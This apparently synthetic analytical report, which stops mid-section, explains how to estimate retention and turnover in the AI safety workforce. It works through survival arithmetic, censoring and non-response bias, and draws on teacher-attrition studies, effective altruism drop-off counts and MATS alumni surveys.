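# Estimating retention and turnover in the AI safety workforce

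## What counts as staying and leaving

AI safety is the research, engineering, policy and support work intended to keep advanced artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Retention in that workforce is the share of a defined group still doing AI safety work after a stated time, such as five years after starting their first job in the field. Turnover is the number of staff who leave a single organization in a period, divided by its average staff in that period. Nobody keeps a census of the field, so estimates of both come from partial sources such as alumni surveys, staff lists and counts of resignations, and the people who compile them define "staying" differently.

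*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated the AI safety workforce at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), up from 400 in 2022. Companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. MATS Research, which runs an AI safety research fellowship, also included nonprofits, for-profit safety organizations, think tanks, funders and government bodies in 23 interviews about hiring in late 2025. Universities employ professors and doctoral students who work on AI safety, and some researchers have no employer and live on grants. Fellows hold research or training placements that last weeks or months and are usually funded.

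Fellowships are also the usual way into the field, at least for researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. That yearly flow is about twice the stock, the number of people the headcount found in the field in 2025. The two figures are hard to reconcile without knowing how many fellows stay, but some people do several fellowships in a row, so the flow may count them more than once.

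Other people enter the field by routes that leave fewer records. Organizations can typically hire finance and legal staff from outside the AI safety community, according to the same review, while generalists mostly get their first job through personal connections. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, adds career guidance, events and university groups to these routes. An experienced accountant or an engineer who transfers within a company appears in no fellowship's alumni records, so a study of alumni cannot measure how long such people stay.

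### Leaving a job and leaving the field

An employer exit happens when someone leaves an organization, whether or not they keep working on AI safety. A field exit happens when someone stops all AI safety work, including independent work.

US education statisticians have long made the same distinction for schoolteachers. *Teacher Turnover* (2024), from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), sorts teachers into stayers, movers and leavers. Of those who taught in public schools in 2020–21, 84 percent taught at the same school a year later, 8 percent taught at a different school and 8 percent no longer taught. Counting departures school by school would therefore give 16 percent, twice the share that left teaching. In private schools, 6 percent moved and 12 percent left, so the same count would give 18 percent, one and a half times the share that left teaching. Because this ratio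 varies even within one occupation in one year, no fixed factor can convert employer exits into field exits.

Confusing leaving an employer with leaving the field can produce alarming attrition figures. In Shanker Blog's *Do Half Of New Teachers Leave The Profession Within Five Years?*, Matt Di Carlo cites a finding that 70 percent of the teachers hired in Philadelphia for 1999–2000 had left the district within six years. He adds that this kind of analysis significantly inflates the number who quit teaching, because it usually relies on payroll data, which doesn't show who took a teaching job in another district. Similarly, an AI safety nonprofit's staff list doesn't show which former employees still work in the field.

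Unlike the teachers in the school figures, AI safety researchers can also leave the field without leaving their employer, because the companies with the best-known safety teams employ far more people on other work. In an invented example, a woman does a six-month fellowship from January 2020, then a year of independent research on a grant, then two years at a nonprofit. In July 2023 she joins the safety team of an AI company, and in January 2025 she transfers to a product team at the same company, where she still works at the end of that year.

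| What counts as staying | Has she left by the end of 2025? | Time counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working for her first employer, the nonprofit | Yes, in mid-2023 | 2 years |
| Working for her current employer, the company | No | 2.5 years so far |
| Holding a salaried AI safety job | Yes, at the end of 2024 | 3.5 years |
| Doing AI safety work of any kind, including the fellowship and the grant | Yes, at the end of 2024 | 5 years |
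| Being funded or employed by any organization that supports AI safety work | No | 6 years so far |

All five lines are true of her. The retention figures in this report are meant to measure the fourth, which describes a field exit, but few sources measure it directly. Her field exit would not appear in the company's resignation records, because she never resigned. A researcher who looked her up online and took the company's name as proof of AI safety work would count her as retained.

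The fourth definition also has unclear boundaries. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* included company teams that work full-time on technical safety, but acknowledged that large numbers of other staff might work on safety some of the time. If the woman in the example spent one day a week testing her product for dangerous behaviour, an FTE count could include her as a fifth of a worker, while a headcount would either include or exclude her. Someone who moves from research to grantmaking or operations has changed occupation but, on most readings, stayed in the field.

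Breaks also make it hard to tell who has left. A researcher between two grants may be unemployed for four months and then resume work. Di Carlo reports estimates that 20 to 25 percent of teachers who leave eventually return. A study that checks people on a single date will classify some temporary absences as permanent and miss people who left and returned before the check.

### From yearly exit rates to retention

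The annual exit rate is the share of the people present at the start of a year who have left by its end. Retention after several years is what survives each year's rate in turn. If *e*₁ is the exit rate in the first year, *e*₂ in the second and so on, and if nobody returns, retention after *n* years is

(1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × … × (1 − *e*ₙ).

Suppose 100 people enter the field together, and 20, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent of those still in it leave in each of the next five years, respectively. That leaves 80 people after the first year, 72 after the second, and about 68, 65 and 62 after the following three. Subtracting the sum of the rates (20 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 45) from 100 gives 55, which is too few because each later rate applies to a smaller group.

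The larger danger is having only one of the five rates, even if it is measured perfectly. An analyst who followed the group for its first year and assumed that 20 percent would leave every year would predict that 33 of the original 100 people remain after five years (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). One who studied only people in their fifth year would find 5 percent leaving and, by the same method, predict 77.

Exit rates often fall over time, and this can happen even if no one becomes more committed. If 30 of 100 entrants are loosely attached and leave at 50 percent a year, while the other 70 leave at 5 percent, then 18.5 percent of the group leaves in the first year. By the second year many of the loosely attached have gone, so the rate drops to about 13 percent, and in the third it is about 10 percent, though no individual's chance of leaving has changed. A rate measured among veterans is therefore a poor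 guide to how many newcomers will leave.

NCES followed a cohort of public school teachers who began in 2007 or 2008. According to Education Research Report's *Mentors and salary level impact percentage of beginning teachers* (2015), 10 percent were not teaching a year later, and the share rose to 12, 15 and 17 percent over the next three years. After the first year, the net loss was between 2 and 3.5 percent a year of those still teaching. Extrapolating from the first year would have predicted that 34 percent would be gone after four years, twice the share NCES found.

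Leaving rates need not keep falling as experience grows. In the 2024 NCES figures, 15 percent of private school teachers with under 3 years' experience left the profession, compared with 7 percent of those with 10 to 14 years and 12 percent of those with 15 or more. The higher rate in the last group is presumably due in part to retirement. Few people have worked on AI safety long enough to show what happens late in a career.

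Before the cohort study, the common claim was that nearly half of new teachers leave within five years. Di Carlo traces it to Richard Ingersoll of the University of Pennsylvania, who estimated a loss of 46 percent. Ingersoll used a large national survey that followed up with some of its teachers after only one year, so he chained together the exit probabilities for teachers in each of their first five years, using arithmetic like that above. The method is legitimate, and it may be the only one available to a field with short records. But it combines people who started at different times, which assumes that today's new teachers will leave at the same rate in their fifth year as today's fifth-year teachers do. It also could not account for teachers who came back.

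Part of the gap between 46 and 17 percent comes from what the figures cover rather than how they were calculated. Ingersoll, quoted in a press report that a blog reposted as Big Education Ape's *Study* (2015), pointed out that his figure included private as well as public schools and ran to the fifth year rather than the fourth. He also thought 17 percent might be too low, and said a better figure would include teachers who left and then returned within the first five years. Even careful estimates from the same agency's surveys, in an occupation with millions of members, left considerable room for disagreement.

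### People who have not left yet

A researcher who entered AI safety in October 2024 and is still there in October 2026 has stayed for two years so far, but how long she will stay in total is unknown. Statisticians call her career censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event of interest, here her leaving, happened. Most careers are censored in a field where most people arrived recently.

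One way round the problem is to measure tenure, which is how long workers have been with their current employer when surveyed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does this for the whole economy every two years. Tenure data are easy to collect but can be misread. The Bureau warns that median tenure can fall during economic growth, as new people enter the workforce and experienced workers move to better jobs, and that it can rise in a recession if the newest workers are the first to lose their jobs.

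AI safety has grown so fast that the median worker would have little experience in the field even if nobody had ever left. With no exits, the median worker joined when the field was half its present size. Headcounts of 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply that the field doubled about every two years, so the median worker would have had about two years' experience. (The 2025 list covers more organizations than the earlier one, so real growth was probably slower and the median somewhat longer.) The median man in the US workforce had been with his current employer for 4.3 years in January 2026, so comparing the two figures would make turnover in AI safety look high even if nobody had left.

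The spread of tenures in a growing field does not by itself show how quickly people leave. If a field grows at a steady rate *g* and people leave at a constant rate *d*, entrants must arrive at the rate *g* + *d*, and the number of workers with *a* years of tenure is proportional to e^(−(*g* + *d*)*a*). Growth and exits appear only as a sum. With continuously compounded rates, a field that grows at 35 percent a year and loses nobody has the same spread of tenures as one that grows at 15 percent and loses 20 percent, and the median tenure in both is about two years.

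Averaging only the stays of people who have left is no better, because in a young field those stays have to be short. Anyone who entered in 2023 and left by 2026 stayed for three years at most, and people who will stay for twenty years cannot be in the sample yet.

Censoring can also make a programme's retention look better than it is. Suppose a fellowship sends 100 people into the field in one year, 200 the next and 400 the year after, and each cohort has exit rates of 20, 10 and 5 percent in its first, second and third years. When the oldest cohort has had three years, about 68 of its members remain, along with 144 of the second cohort and 320 of the newest. The programme can correctly report that 76 percent of its alumni still work in AI safety, but its three-year retention is 68 percent. The reported figure is eight points higher because the newer, larger cohorts have had less time to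 leave, and the programme can keep it high for as long as it keeps growing.

The fix is to compute each year's exit rate only from people observed for that year, then multiply as before. In the example, the first year's rate uses all 700 alumni, the second year's uses 300 and the third year's uses 100, and the product is 68 percent. This requires a start date and a leaving date for each person, which a single total does not provide. For its teacher study, NCES interviewed the same people over several years, which it contrasted with the "snapshot" that most teacher surveys take.

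### Out of how many

Every retention figure is a fraction, and reports tend to define the numerator much more clearly than the denominator. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives unusually full figures for one intake, the summer 2026 fellowship. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 reached the last stage of selection, 189 made it onto a mentor's ranked list and 126 received offers. Offers therefore went to 5.7 percent of all applicants, 16 percent of those who reached the last stage and two-thirds of those whom mentors ranked.

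The outcomes for those people are not known yet, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that 120 of the 126 take up their places, 114 finish, 100 find a post or grant in AI safety, and 80 are still in the field two years later. Retention is then 67 percent of those who started the fellowship, 70 percent of those who completed it and 80 percent of those who ever took up AI safety work. A programme that wants to know what its training leads to should probably divide by the 120 who started. An employer that wants to know how long new recruits stay would divide by the 100 who took up AI safety work, and should count from the day each began.

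Staff figures have the same problem. If 10 people leave a safety team that averages 40 people over a year, turnover is 25 percent for the team but 0.25 percent for a company of 4,000. Turnover also differs from the annual exit rate, which counts only people employed at the start of the year. If a nonprofit grows from 20 people to 30 during a year and 5 leave, turnover is 5 divided by the average of 25, or 20 percent. But if 2 of those 5 were hired that same year, only 3 of the original 20 left, and the annual exit rate is 15 percent. Fixed-term posts can also distort turnover. An organization with 20 permanent staff that hosts 10 fellows at a time, for six months each, has 20 fellows finish every year. If it counts them as staff, its turnover is 67 percent even if no permanent employee leaves.

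A retention rate from a survey is usually a share of the people who replied. Suppose that two years after the invented fellowship, 80 of the 114 people who completed it still work on AI safety and 34 have left, and all of them are sent a questionnaire. Those still in the field read the mailing list and know the organizers, so 60 of the 80 reply, compared with only 10 of the 34 who have left. The survey finds that 60 out of 70, or 86 percent, still work on AI safety, when the true figure is 70 percent. This is non-response bias, the error that arises when the people who answer differ from the people who do not. The bias could run the other way if those still in the field were too busy to reply, but the first pattern seems more likely when a programme writes to its own alumni.

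A larger survey with the same pattern of non-response would have the same bias, but its estimate would look more precise. Retention among the 114 alumni could be anywhere from 53 percent (60 of 114), if all 44 who did not reply had left the field, to 91 percent, if all of them were still in it.

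## Drop-off measured in the effective altruism community

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Many early AI safety workers came into the field through it. Since at least 2014, members have tried to count how many people drift away from the movement. No comparable series exists for AI safety alone, so these counts are the closest thing to a long record of who stays. Estimates of the share who have left after about five years range from below 10 percent to above 80 percent, mostly because they cover different groups and define leaving differently.

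### Counting acquaintances

In 2018 Joey Savoie, who had worked for four effective altruist organizations, listed the people he had met in his first year in the movement, about five years earlier. He kept the 38 who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months, had acted on it (for example, by taking a job or a donation pledge, or running a local group), and had stayed close enough for him to know what became of them. He treated 16 as equivalent to people who give away half their income, because the movement came first in most of their decisions, and 22 as equivalent to people who give a tenth. By 2018, 9 of the 16 and 8 of the 22 were still at about their original level, so 44 percent of the more committed group and 64 percent of the less committed group had drifted.

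Savoie later estimated that about three-quarters of the more committed people who had drifted had not left, but now belonged with the 10 percent donors. *More empirical data on 'value drift'* (Todd 2020), a review by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, estimates that only about 2 of the 16 people in the more committed group, or 12.5 percent, had left altogether. The less committed group had no lower category to fall into, so its 64 percent is closer to a true drop-out rate. Savoie suspected that even his high figures were too low, since he tends to befriend dedicated people and lose touch with those who leave.

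An anonymous commenter tried the same exercise on the 17 people on the 2011 team of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organizations, and judged that about 4 had dropped out after six and a half years. When Todd looked again in 2020, after nine years, he counted 3, plus 2 who had become less involved. Comments on the original post suggest how the number of dropouts could fall over time. One reader believed that a member of the team had returned to a job at CEA, while another pointed to a member who had stopped identifying with the movement. In a group of 17, reclassifying one person changes the drop-off rate by about six percentage points. One of the 17 also objected to calling them a founding team, because in 2011 they were all students and volunteers, some of whom gave about five hours a week for a year.

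Todd's most useful sample is the attendance list of a weekend retreat that CEA ran in 2014. The list has 69 names and recorded at the time who attended as staff or as a speaker, so nobody had to guess later how involved people had been. Todd and his colleagues judged from memory who was still involved, checking their own records when in doubt. They counted people as still involved if they were doing at least as much as keeping the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a tenth of their income. After six years, about 10 of the 69 (14 percent) had dropped out, including none of the 14 staff and only one of the 24 speakers. Among the 45 people who were not speakers, 20 percent had dropped out. If nobody was both staff and a speaker (Todd writes that the two lists mostly did not overlap), then 9 of the remaining 31 had dropped out, or 29 percent.

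The 4 percent and 29 percent rates differ greatly, but both come from very small groups. One departure among 24 people is statistically compatible with a true rate between almost zero and about 21 percent. It was also easy for people who had started out highly involved to count as retained. A speaker who gave up a career in the movement and became a donor would still qualify.

### Three estimates from surveys and pledges

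Rethink Priorities, a research organization, analyses an annual survey of the movement that provides larger samples. In its *EA Survey 2018*, Peter Hurford and David Moss gave three estimates of the share of people still involved after four or five years: about 16, 60 and 74 percent.

The 16 percent comes from matching encrypted email addresses across surveys. Among people who gave an address in 2015, 16 percent appeared with the same address in 2017 and 15 percent in 2018. Among those who gave one in 2017, 27 percent came back a year later. The analysis describes 16 percent as a figure for four to five years, but the matches behind it span only two or three. If everyone whose address disappeared had left the community, 84 percent of the 2015 group would have quit within two years and almost nobody in the third. It is far more likely that most of them had changed their address, left the email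 field blank or skipped a survey. Hurford and Moss themselves distrusted the figure because people change addresses. Two years later, Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, a technical write-up of the 2020 survey, calculated that an average respondent could be tracked over only 1.3 surveys.

The analysts got the 60 percent figure by comparing totals rather than tracking individuals. Everyone who took the 2014 survey must have joined the movement by then. If they had all stayed and kept answering, at least as many people in the 2018 survey would have reported joining in 2014 or earlier. By Todd's account, about 1,500 people took the 2014 survey, but only 885 respondents in 2018 reported joining that early, or 59 percent of the 2014 total.

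This method does not require anyone to enter the same address twice, but it can err in both directions. Hurford and Moss warned that people who had joined by 2014 but missed that year's survey could answer the 2018 one and offset those who had left, making retention look too high. A reader replied that people who had stayed could also miss the 2018 survey, and that answering gets more tedious every year, so the figure was if anything too low. Hurford agreed but added that either effect made the true rate hard to estimate.

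The denominator is uncertain as well. The 2014 survey team counted 2,408 respondents, of whom 1,146 gave enough data to use, and 813 of those considered themselves members of the movement. None of these counts matches Todd's denominator of 1,500. Dividing the same 885 people by each count gives a retention of 37, 77 or 109 percent. Retention cannot exceed 100 percent, so the last figure can only mean that the later survey reached a larger share of the early members than the first one did.

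The 74 percent figure is based on Giving What We Can's 2014 impact analysis, not on the survey. The organization reported that 1.7 percent of members left each year and another 4.7 percent went silent, meaning that they had not answered its messages for two years. It estimated that 5.8 percent of members stopped donating each year, which leaves 74 percent after five years. Most of that estimated loss is a guess about members who did not reply. If all the silent members had still been giving, the five-year figure would be 92 percent, and if none had, it would be 72 percent.

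Hurford and Moss thought 74 percent was probably too high because it extrapolates one year's trend over five years. The two-year wait before a member counts as silent would also make the figure too high, since many members of a growing organization have not belonged long enough to count as silent. But the yearly rate came from a membership with many newcomers, who usually leave fastest, and that would make the extrapolation too pessimistic. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

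The three figures differ because one counts people who gave the same address in a later survey, another counts people who belong to the population that fills in surveys, and the last counts people who are presumed to be honouring a pledge. Asked which he believed, Hurford said the real rate was probably close to 60 percent. A commenter suggested that people might keep their ideas but stop answering the census. Someone else replied that this could not explain the loss at Giving What We Can, where members had only to confirm a pledge. That is a fair reply, but most of that loss also consists of members who ignored a short message, and they are not known to have stopped giving.

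### Engagement and drop-out

Todd's review compares these samples and concludes that the drop-out rate depends mainly on how engaged people are, above all on whether their friends and colleagues belong to the movement. His own five-year estimates are about 10 percent for people who are highly engaged and socially integrated (he thought there were around 500), 20 percent for the 2,000 most engaged, 30 percent for enthusiasts without many social ties and 40 percent for pledge-takers who are not otherwise involved. The 20 percent estimate has been the most influential. Later writers usually treat it as the share who leave, but Todd wrote that his estimates focused on decreasing involvement, a wider category, and were "not especially robust".

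He expected the drop-off rate to fall over time. For the most engaged core, he illustrated this with losses of 10 percent in the first five years, 7 percent in the next five and 15 percent over the following twenty, which would leave about 71 percent still involved after thirty years. He had no data beyond ten years, and most members were under 35, so the effect of children, mortgages and middle age on drop-off was still unknown.

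Matt Lerner, replying to Todd, pooled the five-year drop-out rates in a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that each group has its own true rate and estimates how those rates are spread. The average was about 23 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 5 to 41. Todd objected that the groups were too different to pool. Lerner answered that he had chosen the method because of those differences, and reran it with a term for engagement. High engagement lowered five-year drop-out by 21 percentage points in one version and by 31 in another, where the rates were 7 percent for highly engaged groups and 38 percent for the rest. The size of the effect depended on the model because the samples were too few and too small to estimate it precisely.

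It is harder to say why engaged people leave less often. Friends and a job in the movement may keep them there, or people who would have stayed anyway may be more likely to seek such jobs and be asked to speak at retreats. *Engagement* also discusses a problem with surveys. If people with little involvement leave or stop answering, those who remain from an early cohort will look more engaged than newcomers even if no one's involvement has grown. A single year's survey cannot distinguish this from a real increase in involvement. Forecasting how many of a known group will stay doesn't require knowing why engaged people stay, but the reason matters to a programme that hopes to improve retention by building friendships among its participants.

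The most engaged people who work at effective altruist organizations are the group closest to salaried AI safety staff, and CEA checked on some of them a year after Todd's review. In *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics*, Ben West started with the 129 people who had said they worked for such an organization when they applied to a 2020 online conference. He found 70 percent of them by matching their details against records from CEA's 2021 events, its online forum, its donation platform and other programmes. He then looked up the other 39 by hand, on LinkedIn and on their organizations' websites.

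Sixteen of the 39 still had the job they had listed, 5 had a new job that West considered part of the movement, and he personally knew that 8 more were involved. Three had only ever been volunteers, and he could find nothing about one. The remaining 6 seemed to have left their employer without taking another effective altruist job. Six of 129 is 4.7 percent, so West put annual retention at 95.3 percent. Todd's estimate of 20 percent drop-off over five years implies almost the same annual retention, 95.6 percent.

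The agreement is less impressive than it looks because, with only six leavers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 percent. Also, West looked up the jobs of only the 39 people whom the matching had missed. He counted the other 90 as retained because they had attended an event, donated, or read at least one forum post while logged in, but any of them could have quit their job and kept reading the forum. Of the 35 employees he traced by hand, 6 had left (17 percent). Those 35 had no recorded contact with CEA that year, so they were presumably more likely than the others to have left. The share of all 126 real employees who left this kind of work within about a year is therefore probably between 5 and 17 percent, and closer to 5.

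The check is also the best evidence of how badly automatic matching understates retention. Its matching was better than the survey's because it used accounts, names and LinkedIn details as well as email addresses. It still failed to find 30 percent of the group, although only about 5 percent had demonstrably left.

CEA later published an analysis of members it regarded as highly engaged. Its staff first checked whether each person still had one of CEA's community-building grants or worked at a related organization. If not, they looked at programme data and LinkedIn, or asked the person or someone who knew them, and judged whether the person still met the definition. In the comments, a reader who had worked on the 2018 survey analysis asked whether the staff had reached a definite answer about everyone, and if not, whether they had excluded the unclear cases from the percentages or counted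 them as having stayed or left.

The treatment of unclear cases matters because people who have left are harder to trace, as with non-response in a survey of alumni. If 80 of 100 people are certainly still involved, 5 have certainly left and 15 are unclear, leaving out the unclear cases gives a retention rate of 94 percent. That is almost the same as the 95 percent that results from assuming all 15 stayed. If all 15 had left, the rate would be 80 percent.

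The same commenter questioned the label. More than half of the respondents to the annual survey, and perhaps two-thirds, met CEA's definition of an engaged member, which is someone who takes significant action because of the movement's principles. Current employees of effective altruist organizations were only about 10 percent of them. A retention rate for the wider group would be a poor guide to the rate for employees.

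### After 2021

Todd assumed in all his estimates that the movement would continue in roughly its current form, and noted that it had not yet been through a major scandal. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder, one of the movement's largest donors, was later convicted of fraud. None of the cohorts above extends past that date. In January 2022 Todd commented on his review that its data were still the best he knew of on community drop-out, and there appears to have been no comparable count since.

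Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024* includes posts on demographics, how people get involved and what helps them have an impact, but it lists none that tracks earlier respondents over time. The survey did ask respondents how likely they were to still be involved in three years. About 86 percent thought it likely, 9 percent gave even odds and 5 percent thought it unlikely, with highly engaged respondents somewhat more confident. The analysts pointed out that the survey missed people who had already left. Most of Savoie's acquaintances had also been very confident that they would stay involved.

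Two other sources describe involvement after the collapse. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers (2024) summarise survey results in which about 39 percent of respondents said they had become less engaged over the previous year. Participation in CEA's programmes fell in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, according to *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026). We cannot calculate a retention rate from either source, because most people who become less engaged do not leave, and total participation can rise while existing participants leave if enough new ones join.

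### Comparisons with churches and vegetarians

*Retention in EA*, a series of posts about CEA's efforts to keep its members, compares Todd's figure of 20 percent drop-off in five years with figures for Southern Baptist youth groups, vegetarians and volunteers in the American civil rights movement. The author spent one day on the question and guessed that effective altruism was slightly above average at keeping people. The comparisons mostly show how much converting figures to make them comparable can change them.

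The church figures come from a survey of people who had attended youth ministries at large conservative Southern Baptist churches as teenagers. Of those who had been the most involved, 42 percent no longer reported high involvement. Because they had left the youth groups at different times, the author assumed a constant yearly loss, estimated it at 14.5 percent from the respondents' ages, and calculated a five-year drop-out rate of 54 percent. A commenter argued that people in Todd's estimate could become much less involved and still count as involved, so the fair comparison was the 8 percent who no longer reported even moderate involvement. With the same correction for age, that becomes about 10 percent over five years. By that standard, the churches kept their most committed teenagers at least as well as effective altruism kept its members.

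The author replied that the researchers had recruited respondents through church mailing lists and Facebook groups. Moderate involvement meant going to church roughly once a month, which is little more than one would expect of someone who answers a church's questionnaire. This is a good reason to distrust the 8 percent figure and, to a lesser extent, the 42 percent figure.

Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, estimated that the average vegetarian remains one for 3.9 to 7.2 years. If people leave at a constant rate, that rate is one divided by the average stay, so 14 to 26 percent give up each year. The author first entered these figures in the table as the five-year rate. A commenter pointed out that this could not be right, because more than half of vegetarians would then last ten years. The author agreed and corrected the five-year rate in the text to 53 to 77 percent,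 but the table still has the old numbers, and the series still suggests that effective altruism may be slightly worse at retention than vegetarianism. The corrected figures suggest that effective altruism is better at retention, or at most that the two are equal if the right comparison is with pledge-takers who have no other involvement.

Another reader questioned the assumption that people leave at a constant rate. The estimate for vegetarians averages current vegetarians, whose expected stays are 32 to 49 years, with former ones, most of whom gave up much sooner. Such an average can hide very high early losses. If a tenth of vegetarians last 40 years and the overall average is 5.5 years, the other nine-tenths last only 1.7 years on average. About 90 percent of the whole group would then be gone within five years, compared with 63 percent under a constant rate with the same average. The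 reader doubted that this mattered much for such a rough comparison, and the author was not sure whether a constant rate was a fair assumption. The difference would matter a good deal to anyone trying to convert an average length of stay in AI safety into a retention rate.

The civil rights figures have a similar weakness. Of the students who volunteered for Freedom Summer, a dangerous voter-registration campaign in Mississippi in 1964, 90 percent were active in civil rights at some point in the following five years. The author treated the other 10 percent as a yearly loss, which compounds to 41 percent over five years. But the 10 percent figure, taken at face value, is the share of volunteers who had no further involvement during the whole five years, and the study didn't record when the others stopped.

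### The estimates as annual rates

Converting the main results to yearly rates makes them easier to compare. The conversion assumes a constant rate for simplicity, but losses are probably higher early on.

| Group | What counts as leaving | Period | Share who left | Exit rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savoie's more committed acquaintances (16) | Any clear fall in commitment | 5 years | 44% | 11% |
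| The same 16 people | Leaving altogether | 5 years | 12.5% | 2.6% |
| Savoie's less committed acquaintances (22) | Any clear fall in commitment | 5 years | 64% | 18% |
| Speakers at the 2014 retreat (24) | Doing less than a 10 percent donor | 6 years | 4% | 0.7% |
| Everyone at the 2014 retreat (69) | Doing less than a 10 percent donor | 6 years | 14% | 2.6% |
| Survey respondents, by joining year | Missing from the later survey | 4 years | 40% | 12% |
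| Giving What We Can members | Presumed to have stopped donating | 1 year | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 2,000 most engaged members, Todd's judgement | Becoming less involved | 5 years | 20% | 4.4% |
| Staff of effective altruist organizations (129) | No such job and no contact with CEA | About 1 year | 4.7% | 4.7% |

For people at the centre of the movement, most estimates of complete departure fall between about 1 and 5 percent a year. Estimates above 10 percent come from studies that also count people who only became less involved, or that include people with looser ties. The 2025 headcount of AI safety found 1,100 full-time equivalents. If that many people left at 4.4 percent a year and nobody replaced them, about 880 would remain after five years. At 12 percent a year, about 580 would remain.

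### From the movement to the field

Todd counted people as having dropped out only if they had both stopped engaging with the community and stopped working on what it regards as high-impact paths. Retention in AI safety depends only on whether people still work on AI safety. A researcher who quits a safety team to campaign for farm animals has left the field, but Savoie explicitly did not treat a change of cause as drifting. If she instead takes an ordinary software job and donates a tenth of her salary, she still counts as retained under the test Todd applied to the retreat. Both studies therefore understate exits from any single field, and readers cannot work out by how much because neither study records how many people switched fields.

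Surveys of the movement can also overstate how many people leave AI safety. Someone who stops going to events and answering questionnaires looks as if they have left, even if they still do safety research. One of Todd's commenters knew someone who left the movement because they strongly disagreed with how it handled AI safety, including its encouragement to work at a company that builds advanced AI. Another suggested that drop-out might rise if the movement's concerns became mainstream, because people could find colleagues and employers elsewhere and would have less reason to stay. He called the argument weak and added that this might be quite unlikely. Lerner argued that one of the community's central hopes was for people to keep its values after they left.

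Most members of the early cohorts were not working on AI either. Global health and poverty dominated the first surveys, while concern about AI risk has risen steadily since the question was first asked, as Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* describes. By 2020, more engaged members were more likely to favour long-term risks, which include AI. *Engagement* reports that 58 percent of respondents in the top two levels of engagement ranked one of these risks highest, against 38 percent in the bottom two. The safety workers who came through the movement in those years were therefore probably among its more engaged members, and the lower exit rates are a better guide to their drop-off than the 40 percent loss in the survey.

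Drop-off rates from effective altruism may not apply to newer entrants to AI safety, many of whom never belonged to the movement. CEA estimated, in the opening post of *Retention in EA*, that the movement had 1,500 to 2,500 engaged members across all causes. MATS, a research fellowship, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 intake alone. The movement may have grown since CEA made its estimate, and some applicants surely belong to it, but it seems unlikely that most do. Todd thinks friends in effective altruism keep people there, and newer entrants may have none. Friends and colleagues in AI safety might keep them in the field instead, and a salary probably helps. No one has measured whether people who come from outside the movement leave at 4 percent a year, 12 percent, or a rate not seen within it.

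## What programme alumni and working staff report in surveys

Training programmes know exactly who took part, so they can later ask those people what they are doing. MATS has done this more than once, and its surveys come closer than most sources to a retention study of newcomers to AI safety. Their main weakness is that about half of the alumni don't reply. A survey of people already doing this kind of work instead asked whether they had thought about leaving.

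### MATS's first four cohorts

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, the last of which finished in 2023. Seventy-two people, or 46 percent, replied. Of these, 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment or control, and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while control research tries to prevent harm even from systems that don't.) Another 1.4 percent, or one person, worked on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful. MATS attached an erratum to that figure.

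The first two groups total 56 people, or 78 percent of those who replied, which is close to the 80 percent that MATS reports for all its alumni.

The 78 percent is not quite a retention rate, because some of the other 16 people may have tried AI safety work and left, while others may never have found any after the programme. Leaving the field and failing to enter it call for different remedies. The 49 percent also combines permanent jobs with internships, which end after a few months. If the typical respondent was about a year past the programme, counting the remaining 22 percent as exits would give an annual rate well above the 4 to 12 percent that most counts of effective altruists imply, but an unknown share of that 22 percent never entered the field.

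The larger uncertainty comes from the people who didn't reply. A response rate of 46 percent implies about 157 alumni, so about 85 were silent. If none of them worked in the field, the true share was 56 of 157, or 36 percent. If all of them did, it was 141 of 157, or 90 percent. The gap between these bounds is 54 points, the same as the share who did not reply, and this holds for any survey. Writing *u* for the share of silent alumni who were in the field, the true share *R* is

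*R* = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × *u* ≈ 0.36 + 0.54*u*.

Every ten points of uncertainty about the silent alumni therefore adds 5.4 points of uncertainty about the whole group.

Neither extreme is likely. The lower bound is right only if every alumnus in the field replied and just 16 of the 101 outside it did. The true figure depends on how much more likely alumni in the field were to reply.

| Reply rate of alumni in the field, compared with the others | True share in the field |
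| --- | --- |
| Half as high | 88% |
| The same | 78% |
| Twice as high | 64% |
| Three times as high | 54% |

In the third row, for example, about 100 alumni were in the field and 56 percent of them replied, compared with 28 percent of the other 57. A difference like this seems quite possible in a survey of a programme's own alumni.

Some evidence suggests that silence is a weak sign of leaving. When Ben West traced the staff of effective altruist organizations who had no recorded contact with CEA, only 6 of 35 appeared to have left. But those 35 already had jobs, while MATS alumni were finishing a temporary placement, so the share of silent alumni outside the field could easily be higher. The true figure seems most likely to be between 60 and 80 percent, but the survey alone can't rule out one below 50.

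The survey also predates much of the programme's growth. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS had about 446 alumni by January 2026. The 72 respondents are 16 percent of that number. Almost two-thirds of the alumni finished too late to be surveyed, and they entered a field with more employers and more competition for each post.

### Five months after the extension phase

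MATS followed part of its fifth cohort more closely. The main programme ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and had 63 scholars, as MATS then called its fellows. Fifty applied to continue their research in a four-month extension, and 36 were accepted. Selection depended on a mentor's endorsement, the quality of a research plan and, usually, a grant from an outside funder. The extension ended in late July, and about five months later MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36.

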